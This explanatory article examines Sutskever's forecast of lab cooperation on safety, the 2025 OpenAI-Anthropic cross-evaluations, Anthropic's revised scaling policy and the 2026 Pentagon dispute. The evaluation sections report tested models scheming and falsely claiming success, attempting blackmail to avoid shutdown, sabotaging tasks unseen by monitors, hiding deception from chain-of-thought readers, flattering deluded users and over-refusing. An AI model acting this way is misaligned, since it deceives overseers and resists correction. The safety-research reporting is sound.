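# Ilya Sutskever's forecast that frontier AI labs will grow more cautious and cooperate on safety

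## What Sutskever predicted and why he expected it

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and now heads a smaller rival, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). In November 2025 he predicted that frontier AI labs would become "much more paranoid" about safety as AI grew visibly powerful, and that fierce competitors would start working together on it. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. None has a dependable method of alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, but competition pushes them all to move fast. Sutskever's forecast is hopeful because he expects the labs to come to want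 caution whether or not anyone forces it on them.

Sutskever's forecast covers his competitors and, to some extent, his own company. He was OpenAI's chief scientist, and in November 2023 he took part in a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. In June 2024, he launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as Fortune (2024) reported. SSI's founding statement promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It had raised $3 billion by the time of the forecast, and $7 billion by August 2026 according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

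### Four predictions

Sutskever made the forecast in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 25 November 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. About an hour in, Patel asked what SSI's plan was for making very powerful AI go well, and Sutskever talked mostly about how everybody else would behave.

Sutskever expected companies that compete fiercely to start collaborating on AI safety. He thought this had already begun, because OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models earlier that year. He called that "a first small step" and said it had not existed before.

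He also expected governments and the public to want to do something as AI became more visibly powerful. He predicted only a desire to act, and named no law or policy that would follow from it. Elsewhere in the interview he raised the possibility that regulation might stop companies from deploying fast-learning AI throughout the economy.

Sutskever's boldest prediction was that AI will at some point start to feel powerful to the people who build it, and that "all AI companies" will then make big changes to their approach to safety and become much more paranoid. He explicitly called this a prediction and said we would see whether he was right.

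About twenty minutes later, Sutskever made a fourth prediction, that the labs' strategies will converge. He expected the right strategy to become clearer to everyone as AI grows more powerful. He said the labs need some way to talk to each other, and that each should want its first real superintelligence to be aligned and to care for sentient life, or to care for people, or to be democratic, or some combination. When Patel pressed him on why he expected convergence, Sutskever said he mainly meant alignment strategies, though he thought the technical approaches would probably eventually converge too.

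### What he only hoped for

Alongside his forecasts, Sutskever recommended some ideas without predicting that anyone would adopt them. For example, he thought it would help to have a short list of ideas that companies could use when they are about to build such systems. He did not say who should draw up the list.

Sutskever also said that labs should build AI that cares about sentient life in general. He argued that this might be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He said people seem to feel empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, and that an AI might do the same. It is hard to class this idea as either a hope or a forecast, since he first said he thought everyone would want to build such a system. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps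 trillions of them, so the criterion might do little to keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that it was possibly not the best criterion, but said it had merit and deserved consideration. It seems fairest to treat this weaker claim as his position.

He also wished for a cap on the power of the most powerful superintelligence. He worried that a strong enough system could pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would not like the results. He thought a cap would address many such concerns, but he was unsure how to impose one. A little later he said only that it would be nice if such systems "could be restrained in some ways" or if there were some kind of agreement.

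Sutskever had already called for coordination among the leading developers in May 2023, when he, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). One option they raised was a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, backed by an international inspection body. In 2025, Sutskever was instead talking about a cap on capability itself. Altman and Brockman proposed a cap themselves on 30 November 2026. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that labs agree on limits to superintelligence relative to people, but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

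### Why seeing AI should change behaviour

Sutskever's reasoning starts from the difficulty of imagining future AI. He told Patel that discussing it is like discussing what it is like to be old and frail. You can talk about it and try to picture it, but then you return to a present in which it isn't so. He thought most people who work on AI have this difficulty too, and that they know in the abstract that their systems may become extremely powerful but keep acting on what they see from day to day.

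People currently see AI make mistakes. Sutskever's example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it brings back the first. He attributed this to poor generalisation, meaning that models apply what they have learned to new situations far less well than people do. A system that scores well on hard tests and then fails in this way does not feel powerful, whatever its developers believe about its successors. On this account, when the mistakes recede, people will experience AI's power and change their behaviour, without labs having to become more virtuous.

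Sutskever had already changed his mind about his own company, SSI, because of this argument. SSI's original plan was a "straight shot", in which it would stay out of the market and release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence. He still saw merit in that plan, because market competition forces companies that sell products to make difficult trade-offs. But over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He said that if people cannot imagine what AI will do, they have to be shown, and that even an interesting essay about it does not compare with watching an AI do it. He hedged on what this would mean for SSI's plans, and said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

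Patel favoured gradual release for a different reason. He argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever's argument depends on AI alarming the people around it, and is more fragile than Patel's because gradual exposure can also make people comfortable. Sutskever had raised this problem himself in the interview's opening minute. When Patel remarked on how normal it felt that the world was putting about 1% of GDP into AI, Sutskever replied that "we get used to things pretty fast". He answered that investment figures are abstract, and that people will feel AI's effects on the economy much more strongly. That may be right, but a lab's staff see each model only a little before everyone else, and each is only a little better than the last. He offered no reason to think they will become alarmed at any particular point.

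He gave no date or probability for any of the four predictions. The only range he gave was for AI that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result, which he thought was 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045. He also expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", continuing to improve without becoming that kind of AI.

This leaves the timing of the forecast unclear. The labs' shift towards caution could be a decade or more away if only the new kind of learning system will feel powerful, but it should already have begun if it builds with each improvement to the present kind. Sutskever leaned towards a gradual shift when he counted the OpenAI and Anthropic tests as a beginning, and when he said that each increase in capability would bring some change in how things are done, though he could not say what change. He gave no date for the labs' paranoia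 beyond "at some point".

### The 2023 version

Sutskever told Patel that he had predicted collaboration between rivals in a talk "about three years ago". He most likely meant his TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, which TED says was recorded on 17 October 2023, about two years before the interview. His April 2023 talk at Stanford, *Inside OpenAI* (Stanford eCorner), fits less well because he made no forecast there about rivals working together. In that talk, he described AI as being in a "competitive phase" and expected safety eventually to become the obvious reason for labs not to publish their strongest models for anyone to use.

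The TED talk was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sutskever described as a computer that can be taught to do anything a person can. Near the end he acknowledged that even if OpenAI took every sensible precaution, a huge number of other labs were trying to build AGI too. He answered that many people had overlooked the effect of growing awareness of where AI was heading. A year earlier, he said, hardly anyone outside the field had talked about AI in these terms, but the idea became common once people had talked to a computer and felt understood. He expected that as more people saw where AI was heading, they would start to act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest".

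One of his two pieces of evidence was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies had set up that year. He took it as a sign that collaboration was "already happening", and expected that competitors would later share technical information to make their AI safe. He thought governments might even do the same.

The other was a pledge by OpenAI itself. As Sutskever described it, if computers smarter than humans were very close and some other company was far ahead, OpenAI would help that company instead of competing with it. The written promise in OpenAI's charter is narrower because it covers only a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project. If such a project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even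 chance of success within two years. OpenAI said it made the commitment because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for adequate precautions.

The pledge is weak evidence for the forecast. OpenAI would judge whether a rival's values qualified, and a company can easily make a promise about a situation it doesn't expect to be in. OpenAI's more recent language is looser. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not repeat the pledge, but wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

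Sutskever's claim barely changed between the two versions, though its tone did. In 2023 he thought collaboration was already under way. Two years and several generations of models later, he pointed to a first small step, so by his own account the force he described had worked slowly.

### Fear and assurance: an illustration

This argument relies heavily on self-interest. The example below uses two hypothetical labs and made-up numbers to illustrate how much of the argument self-interest can support.

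Each lab chooses either to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each gets 5. If one races, the racer gets 8 and the other lab gets 2. If both race, neither gains an edge and each gets 5 again. But if anyone races, a disaster that costs each lab 20 occurs with probability *p*. The expected cost of that is 20*p*, which comes off every payoff except the one where both labs are careful. One lab's expected payoffs then look like this:

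| Risk of disaster if anyone races | This lab's choice | Other lab is careful | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05 | Careful | 5 | 1 |
| *p* = 0.05 | Race | 7 | 4 |
| *p* = 0.30 | Careful | 5 | −4 |
| *p* = 0.30 | Race | 2 | −1 |

At *p* = 0.05, racing is always the better choice because it gives a lab 7 rather than 5 if the other lab is careful, and 4 rather than 1 if the other lab races. So both labs race and get 4 each, though they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.30, being careful is better if the other lab is careful (5 against 2), but racing is still better if the other lab races (−1 against −4). The best response to a careful lab switches from racing to being careful at *p* = 0.15, where 8 − 20*p* equals 5.

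This is roughly what Sutskever had in mind. Seeing powerful AI raises the labs' estimate of *p*, and once it passes 0.15 they can cooperate out of pure self-interest. But they may also keep racing, because each lab will race if it expects the other to. A lab does better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 0.15/*p*. That threshold falls as *p* rises, from 50% at *p* = 0.30 to 25% at *p* = 0.60, but it never reaches zero.

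Each lab therefore needs some assurance about what the other will do. A lab that makes a unilateral commitment, promising to hold back whatever its competitors do, risks the worst outcome in the table. A mutual commitment, in which rivals make promises to each other on terms that someone can check, provides that assurance. The labs must also share the fear. If one of them still believes that *p* is 0.05, it will race, and the frightened lab, knowing this, does better to race too. This makes Sutskever's emphasis on showing AI publicly look sensible, because alarming results kept inside one company can frighten only that company.

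A more powerful AI also increases the reward for racing. If the lone racer's gain in the example rises from 8 to 11, the risk needed to make care worthwhile doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30. Sutskever's mechanism works only if fear grows faster than this reward, and he gave no argument that it will. However, the example may understate the case for care because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race raised the probability of disaster by more than 0.15, a lab would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced.

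### What would count for and against

The predictions depend on AI *feeling* powerful, so a defender can always say that it doesn't feel powerful enough yet. The best available evidence of how powerful it feels is what the labs say publicly. Once a lab describes its own systems as dangerous or close to superhuman, it is fair to ask whether its conduct has changed.

**Collaboration on safety.** OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, so a repeat would be only weak evidence for Sutskever's forecast. Stronger evidence would be rivals giving up an advantage to cooperate, for example by sharing access to unreleased models or commercially valuable safety techniques, or by making a mutual commitment with checks. It would count against the forecast if the labs issued joint statements but kept their safety work to themselves, or if they ended their existing cooperation.

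**Governments and the public.** New laws, official demands on the labs and rising public support for limits would count in favour of the forecast if they were responses to what AI can do, rather than to other grievances such as electricity bills. Sutskever would be wrong if AI became plainly more powerful and most voters and governments were unconcerned, or only wanted to speed it up. This is the easiest of the four to satisfy.

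Public warnings are weak evidence of paranoia, because a lab that calls its product dangerous may partly be advertising it. A lab would show paranoia by delaying a release, stopping a training run or restricting its own staff's use of a model, to its own real disadvantage and before anyone forces it to. Its safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold, can also provide evidence. If labs loosen those rules as their models get stronger, that counts against the prediction. Sutskever's prediction covers *all* AI companies, so one cautious lab among several reckless ones would not confirm it.

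**Convergence of alignment strategies.** Sutskever described the common strategy so broadly that almost any lab could already claim to follow it. A more meaningful test is whether the labs' published aims for their most powerful systems come to agree on points where they could easily differ, such as whether an AI should accept shutdown even when it judges that to be a mistake. It would count against his prediction if labs that all regard superintelligence as near kept disagreeing on such points, or if labs adopted the same vocabulary but kept training their systems towards different goals.

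## The 2025 safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models

Sutskever's "first small step" was OpenAI and Anthropic running their in-house safety tests on each other's models in June and early July 2025. They published separate reports on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies have since replaced all six models, so the scores apply only to mid-2025.

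OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, the interface that any paying developer uses to send requests to a model (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, though OpenAI did not list which ones. Relaxing them makes sense because a filter that blocks a dangerous request also hides how the model would have responded. But it means that the results overstate what an ordinary user could have got out of these products.

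### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested how the models handled conflicting instructions. A company that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, which the model should keep following when a user pushes against them. In one test, these instructions contained a secret password, and simulated users tried to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 got a perfect score of 1.000. Claude also did slightly better than o3 in longer conversations where the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions. However, human testers had developed those conversations by probing OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude, which may have had different weaknesses.

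To measure resistance to misuse, OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 disguised forms. An automated grader scored the answers, and the main score covered the most harmful tenth of the attempts. o3 and o4-mini did somewhat better than the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much worse. But after reading the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors explained most of Claude's shortfall. The grader tended to recognise blunt refusals but mark down subtler ones, and it made this error more often with Claude. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, still did better than the two GPT models, which do not.

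That pattern had exceptions. In another test, where the model had to act as a maths tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer, Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off beat Opus 4 with reasoning switched on by a wide margin.

The companies' models differed most on the hallucination tests, which measured how often models state falsehoods as fact. With web browsing disabled, OpenAI asked the models for facts about real people and, in a separate test, asked them short factual questions chosen to be hard for ChatGPT. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, they refused almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers to those questions as the Claude models did, but it also made up far more answers.

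It isn't obvious which behaviour is safer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models are each right half the time when they answer, but one answers all 100 questions and the other only 30. The first gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the second gives 15 of each. The first is better only if a right answer helps more than a wrong one hurts. OpenAI found something close to this on the short questions, where o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

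OpenAI stressed that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, viewed them more favorably in *AI #131 Part 2* (2025), preferring frequent refusals when answers are hard to check. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told Zeff in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025) that OpenAI's models should refuse more and Anthropic's should probably answer more.

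Claude's refusals were also poorly targeted in some cases. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and was still right on only a quarter of those it answered. Opus 4 refused 62% and was right on half of those it answered.

OpenAI's last set of tests looked for scheming, defined here as taking a forbidden action and then lying about it. OpenAI designed the tests, a set of 13 simulated jobs, with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one job, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that using it would give a much better result. In another, it faced an impossible programming task and could falsely report success. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model and averaged the scheming rates. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning schemed comparatively often.

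The two companies' models scored almost the same overall. This slightly favours OpenAI, because the designers had built nearly all the scenarios to catch OpenAI's own smaller reasoning models misbehaving. But some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, so a low score may partly reflect better behaviour under suspected testing.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's half, reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), relied more on open-ended exploration. Agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with each model in unusual settings. An investigator agent also ran 50 longer audits of each model, each about 100 turns long. Researchers wrote some scenarios by hand.

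GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users who asked about making drugs, developing biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks. They often needed little persuasion beyond a direct request. Opus 4 resisted more reliably than those three models but sometimes helped, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

**Sycophancy.** This is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. All the models showed some of it. In the worst cases they came to endorse the delusions of users who seemed paranoid, usually after some pushback at the start. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. (Zeff wrote that the exercise had not directly studied sycophancy, but Anthropic's half did.)

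Anthropic tested models for whistleblowing by placing them inside fictional organisations that were committing large-scale crimes and giving the models broad freedom to act. All of them sometimes reported the crimes to outsiders unprompted, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others. Whether this is a fault is debatable, but a company that deploys a model would want to know about it.

Every model at least sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave it a strong motive and an easy opportunity.

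Anthropic also tested whether the models could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded most often, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. o4-mini was also fairly effective relative to its general ability. o3 refused needlessly most often, in about 4% of some extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. It did not think any of the models showed egregious misalignment, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

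The finding about o3 is probably the most credible in either report, because o3 came out ahead despite the known biases against it. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score the results, which may have favoured Claude. It also ran most tests through a text-based set-up that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice and may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models. The criticisms of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 deserve a little more caution, since a Claude grader could have favoured Claude models there as well.

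Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking of the models or a measure of real-world danger. The scenarios were artificial and deliberately difficult, and each company knew its own models far better than its rival's.

### How much cooperation it was

The exercise was voluntary, covered only models already on the market, and did not require either company to act on the results. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched problems it was already working on, and that the more unusual scenarios helped check whether its models behave well outside the areas it normally tests. It also wanted more standardised testing tools to make future rounds easier. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, but did not credit any of them to Anthropic's tests.

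It was also not new for one lab to test another's model. According to Wired's reporting, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* (2025), OpenAI had already connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models, including on material about self-harm and child abuse. The 2025 tests were new in that both companies consented, relaxed safeguards and published the results. Publication could hurt both companies, because each let its closest competitor announce the faults in its products. The exercise is therefore better evidence for Sutskever's forecast than a joint statement would have been.

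However, the tests did little to solve the assurance problem, in which two labs keep racing because each fears that the other won't slow down. A lab deciding whether to hold back needs to know what its rival is training and how soon the rival will release it. Tests of models that are already out don't provide that information.

Relations between the companies also worsened while they were preparing the reports. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the GPT-5 launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

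Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on Tuesday 29 July, according to Wired's original report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* (2025). That was after the testing and about four weeks before the two companies published the results in August. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* (2025) places the cut in August as well.

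Despite the dispute, Anthropic's spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Zeff reported that a different team at OpenAI had lost access, and Zaremba said this was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped to make such tests more regular. He and Zaremba both hoped that other labs would join in.

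### Whether it happened again

The pilot seems to have had no follow-up in its first year. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the pilot but no second round with OpenAI or similar exchange with another lab.

Fortune wrote in March 2026 that the companies had tested each other's models before release, which would have been a much bigger concession than the one they made. This seems to be a mistake, because OpenAI described the tested models as publicly released, and the tests did not include GPT-5, which was not yet out. A later, unpublished round of tests could in principle explain Fortune's wording.

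Testing that needs no partner did continue. Anthropic had wanted its test materials to be public so that people could assess models without an agreement between developers, and in October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to audit other models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) reports simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These simulations had far wider coverage than the 2025 pilot, but Anthropic ran them alone, so they are evidence of scrutiny between rivals rather than collaboration.

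In October 2025 Anthropic published *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, the result of a smaller collaboration between participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did some models from the same company. At that point, at least, the labs' approaches had not converged as Sutskever expected.

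### The forum and the paper on written reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, which Sutskever cited in 2023 as a sign of collaboration, is a more permanent arrangement than the joint evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published guidance on safety testing and helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities.

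On paper, that agreement goes further than the joint evaluation, because it is ongoing and could cover things a rival can't learn by using a public product. But the members share information in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much they share or whether anyone has acted on it. The agreement also does not require a member to slow down when it learns something alarming.

Researchers from rival labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also wrote a paper together in July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. The paper argues that people can read this text, or have another AI read it, and sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave before it acts. This opportunity is fragile because further training may make the text a less faithful guide to what the model is doing, and future models may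 reason in a form that nobody can read.

OpenAI's scheming tests illustrated the difficulty a month later. OpenAI found that when o3 planned to lie, it usually said so in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception while deceiving people, which would make it harder to monitor.

The paper listed Sutskever as one of four expert endorsers, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had taught him. The paper recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning remains and consider this when deciding how to train and deploy them. A lab that followed this advice might have to give up a more capable way for models to reason because it could no longer read the reasoning, and the paper left that choice to each lab.

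## November 2025 to August 2026: rivalry, a Pentagon dispute and a first training pause

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Three months after Sutskever's forecast, Anthropic withdrew the promise closest to the behaviour he predicted. In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023 as the industry's first safety framework, Anthropic had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew the safeguards its own rules required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

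The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not contain that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company will do whatever its competitors do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For biological and chemical weapons, the first list mostly keeps protections Anthropic already had, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The second list has the harder measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

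Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too.

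This leaves out the case that worries most people, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In terms of the earlier two-lab example, Anthropic now says it will be careful if the other lab is, which could be a step towards a mutual commitment. But nobody has to accept the offer, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

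Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

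Another part of Anthropic's explanation is more damaging to Sutskever's forecast. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its danger thresholds would create agreement about the risks and prompt other companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials could provide stronger evidence, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments also moved slowly, and Anthropic concluded that their engagement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

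That almost directly contradicts Sutskever's second prediction, at least as of February 2026. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its circumstances, but it was also as well placed as anyone to see whether AI's progress was alarming officials. The blurred thresholds are also a problem for his third prediction, because a lab that can't tell when its model has become dangerous may never reach a clear moment at which to become paranoid.

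Critics replied that Anthropic had damaged the trust labs would need to cooperate later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that dropping the promises openly was better than breaking them quietly, but that people had relied on them and breaking them made coordination harder, both between labs and with governments. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy as unworkable, but still wanted to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

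Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the discussion that followed, he said he had always expected this new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of his hopes. One critic replied that political will partly depends on what the labs tell the public, so Anthropic should say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable.

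The old promise was weaker than many people had believed. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since 2024 it had included a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but still saw the change as a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have spurred others to act. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, since eleven had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own.

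Anthropic, one of the most safety-minded labs, loosened its promises about future models as its models were getting stronger. But it did not weaken the protections it already had, and it promised to report publicly every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The change is therefore only moderate evidence against Sutskever's prediction that labs would become more paranoid.

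### The Pentagon dispute, day by day

Anthropic and OpenAI were trading insults in public by early February 2026, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (2026). Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are former colleagues at OpenAI. Within weeks, a dispute with the US Department of Defense briefly put the two companies on the same side.

Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was the first the military cleared for classified systems. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either, but insisted on being able to use AI "for all lawful purposes", as Bond and Brumfiel reported in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The Pentagon objected to a private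 company dictating how the government could use the technology.

US law bars the military from surveilling citizens but allows it to collect and analyse data that companies sell, including people's locations. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, the department wanted to analyse such data in bulk.

On Tuesday 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to drop the restrictions, according to Tech Policy Press' *A timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon dispute*. The government threatened to force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. It also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which could shut it out of government work.

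By about **Wednesday 25 February**, the Pentagon was already looking for a replacement for Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with the AI companies, phoned Altman at least two days before Hegseth acted against Anthropic, according to a New Yorker investigation cited in Hvylya's *Altman swoops in on Pentagon contracts hours after Anthropic defies Hegseth*.

On Thursday 26 February, Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter of support, "We Will Not Be Divided", and urged their own executives to resist the Pentagon's pressure. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in first, as Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI's new fault lines* (2026) reported. This is the same assurance problem, but here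 a government was exploiting it.

That evening Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. He also said he would look for a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified systems. He wanted the contract to exclude uses that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*).

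On the morning of Friday 27 February, Altman repeated the red lines on CNBC, objected to the threat to use the Defense Production Act, and said he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety. Later that day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026).

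### What Sutskever was praising

During the dispute, Sutskever wrote on X that it was extremely good that Anthropic had not backed down, and significant that OpenAI had taken a similar stance. He expected much more challenging situations of this kind in future, and said it would be critical "for fierce competitors to put their differences aside". He was glad to see that happen that day.

He almost certainly wrote this on Friday, before OpenAI announced its deal. He praised the stance that Altman had set out on Thursday evening and repeated on television on Friday morning. Neither his post nor The Verge's reprint of it in *Even Ilya Sutskever weighed in on the Anthropic-Pentagon situation* (2026) mentioned a deal. Goldman reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that the announcement came at the end of that day, hours after an OpenAI staff meeting.

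So it would be unfair to read the post as approval of the deal. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported Altman's memo when Sutskever praised the two companies' cooperation, so anyone following the story could have known that OpenAI was seeking work that Anthropic might be about to lose.

### The deal and its aftermath

OpenAI defended the deal, saying it had kept the red lines and got the Pentagon to accept them. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that OpenAI would build technical safeguards to keep its models behaving as they should. The company claimed its protections went further than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Before the deal, it had considered keeping its models in the cloud, away from weapons themselves, and having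 its own security-cleared researchers monitor how the models were used.

Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo. The disagreement is largely about what the contract counts as surveillance. If it permits whatever the law permits, the military could still analyse data it had bought about Americans. If the contract also rules out such analysis, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly the terms it punished Anthropic for requesting.

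Some of the strongest support for Anthropic came from its rivals' employees. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got (Ma, 2026). Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On 26 March a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, with what Mowshowitz's *AI #162* called a "scathing opinion".

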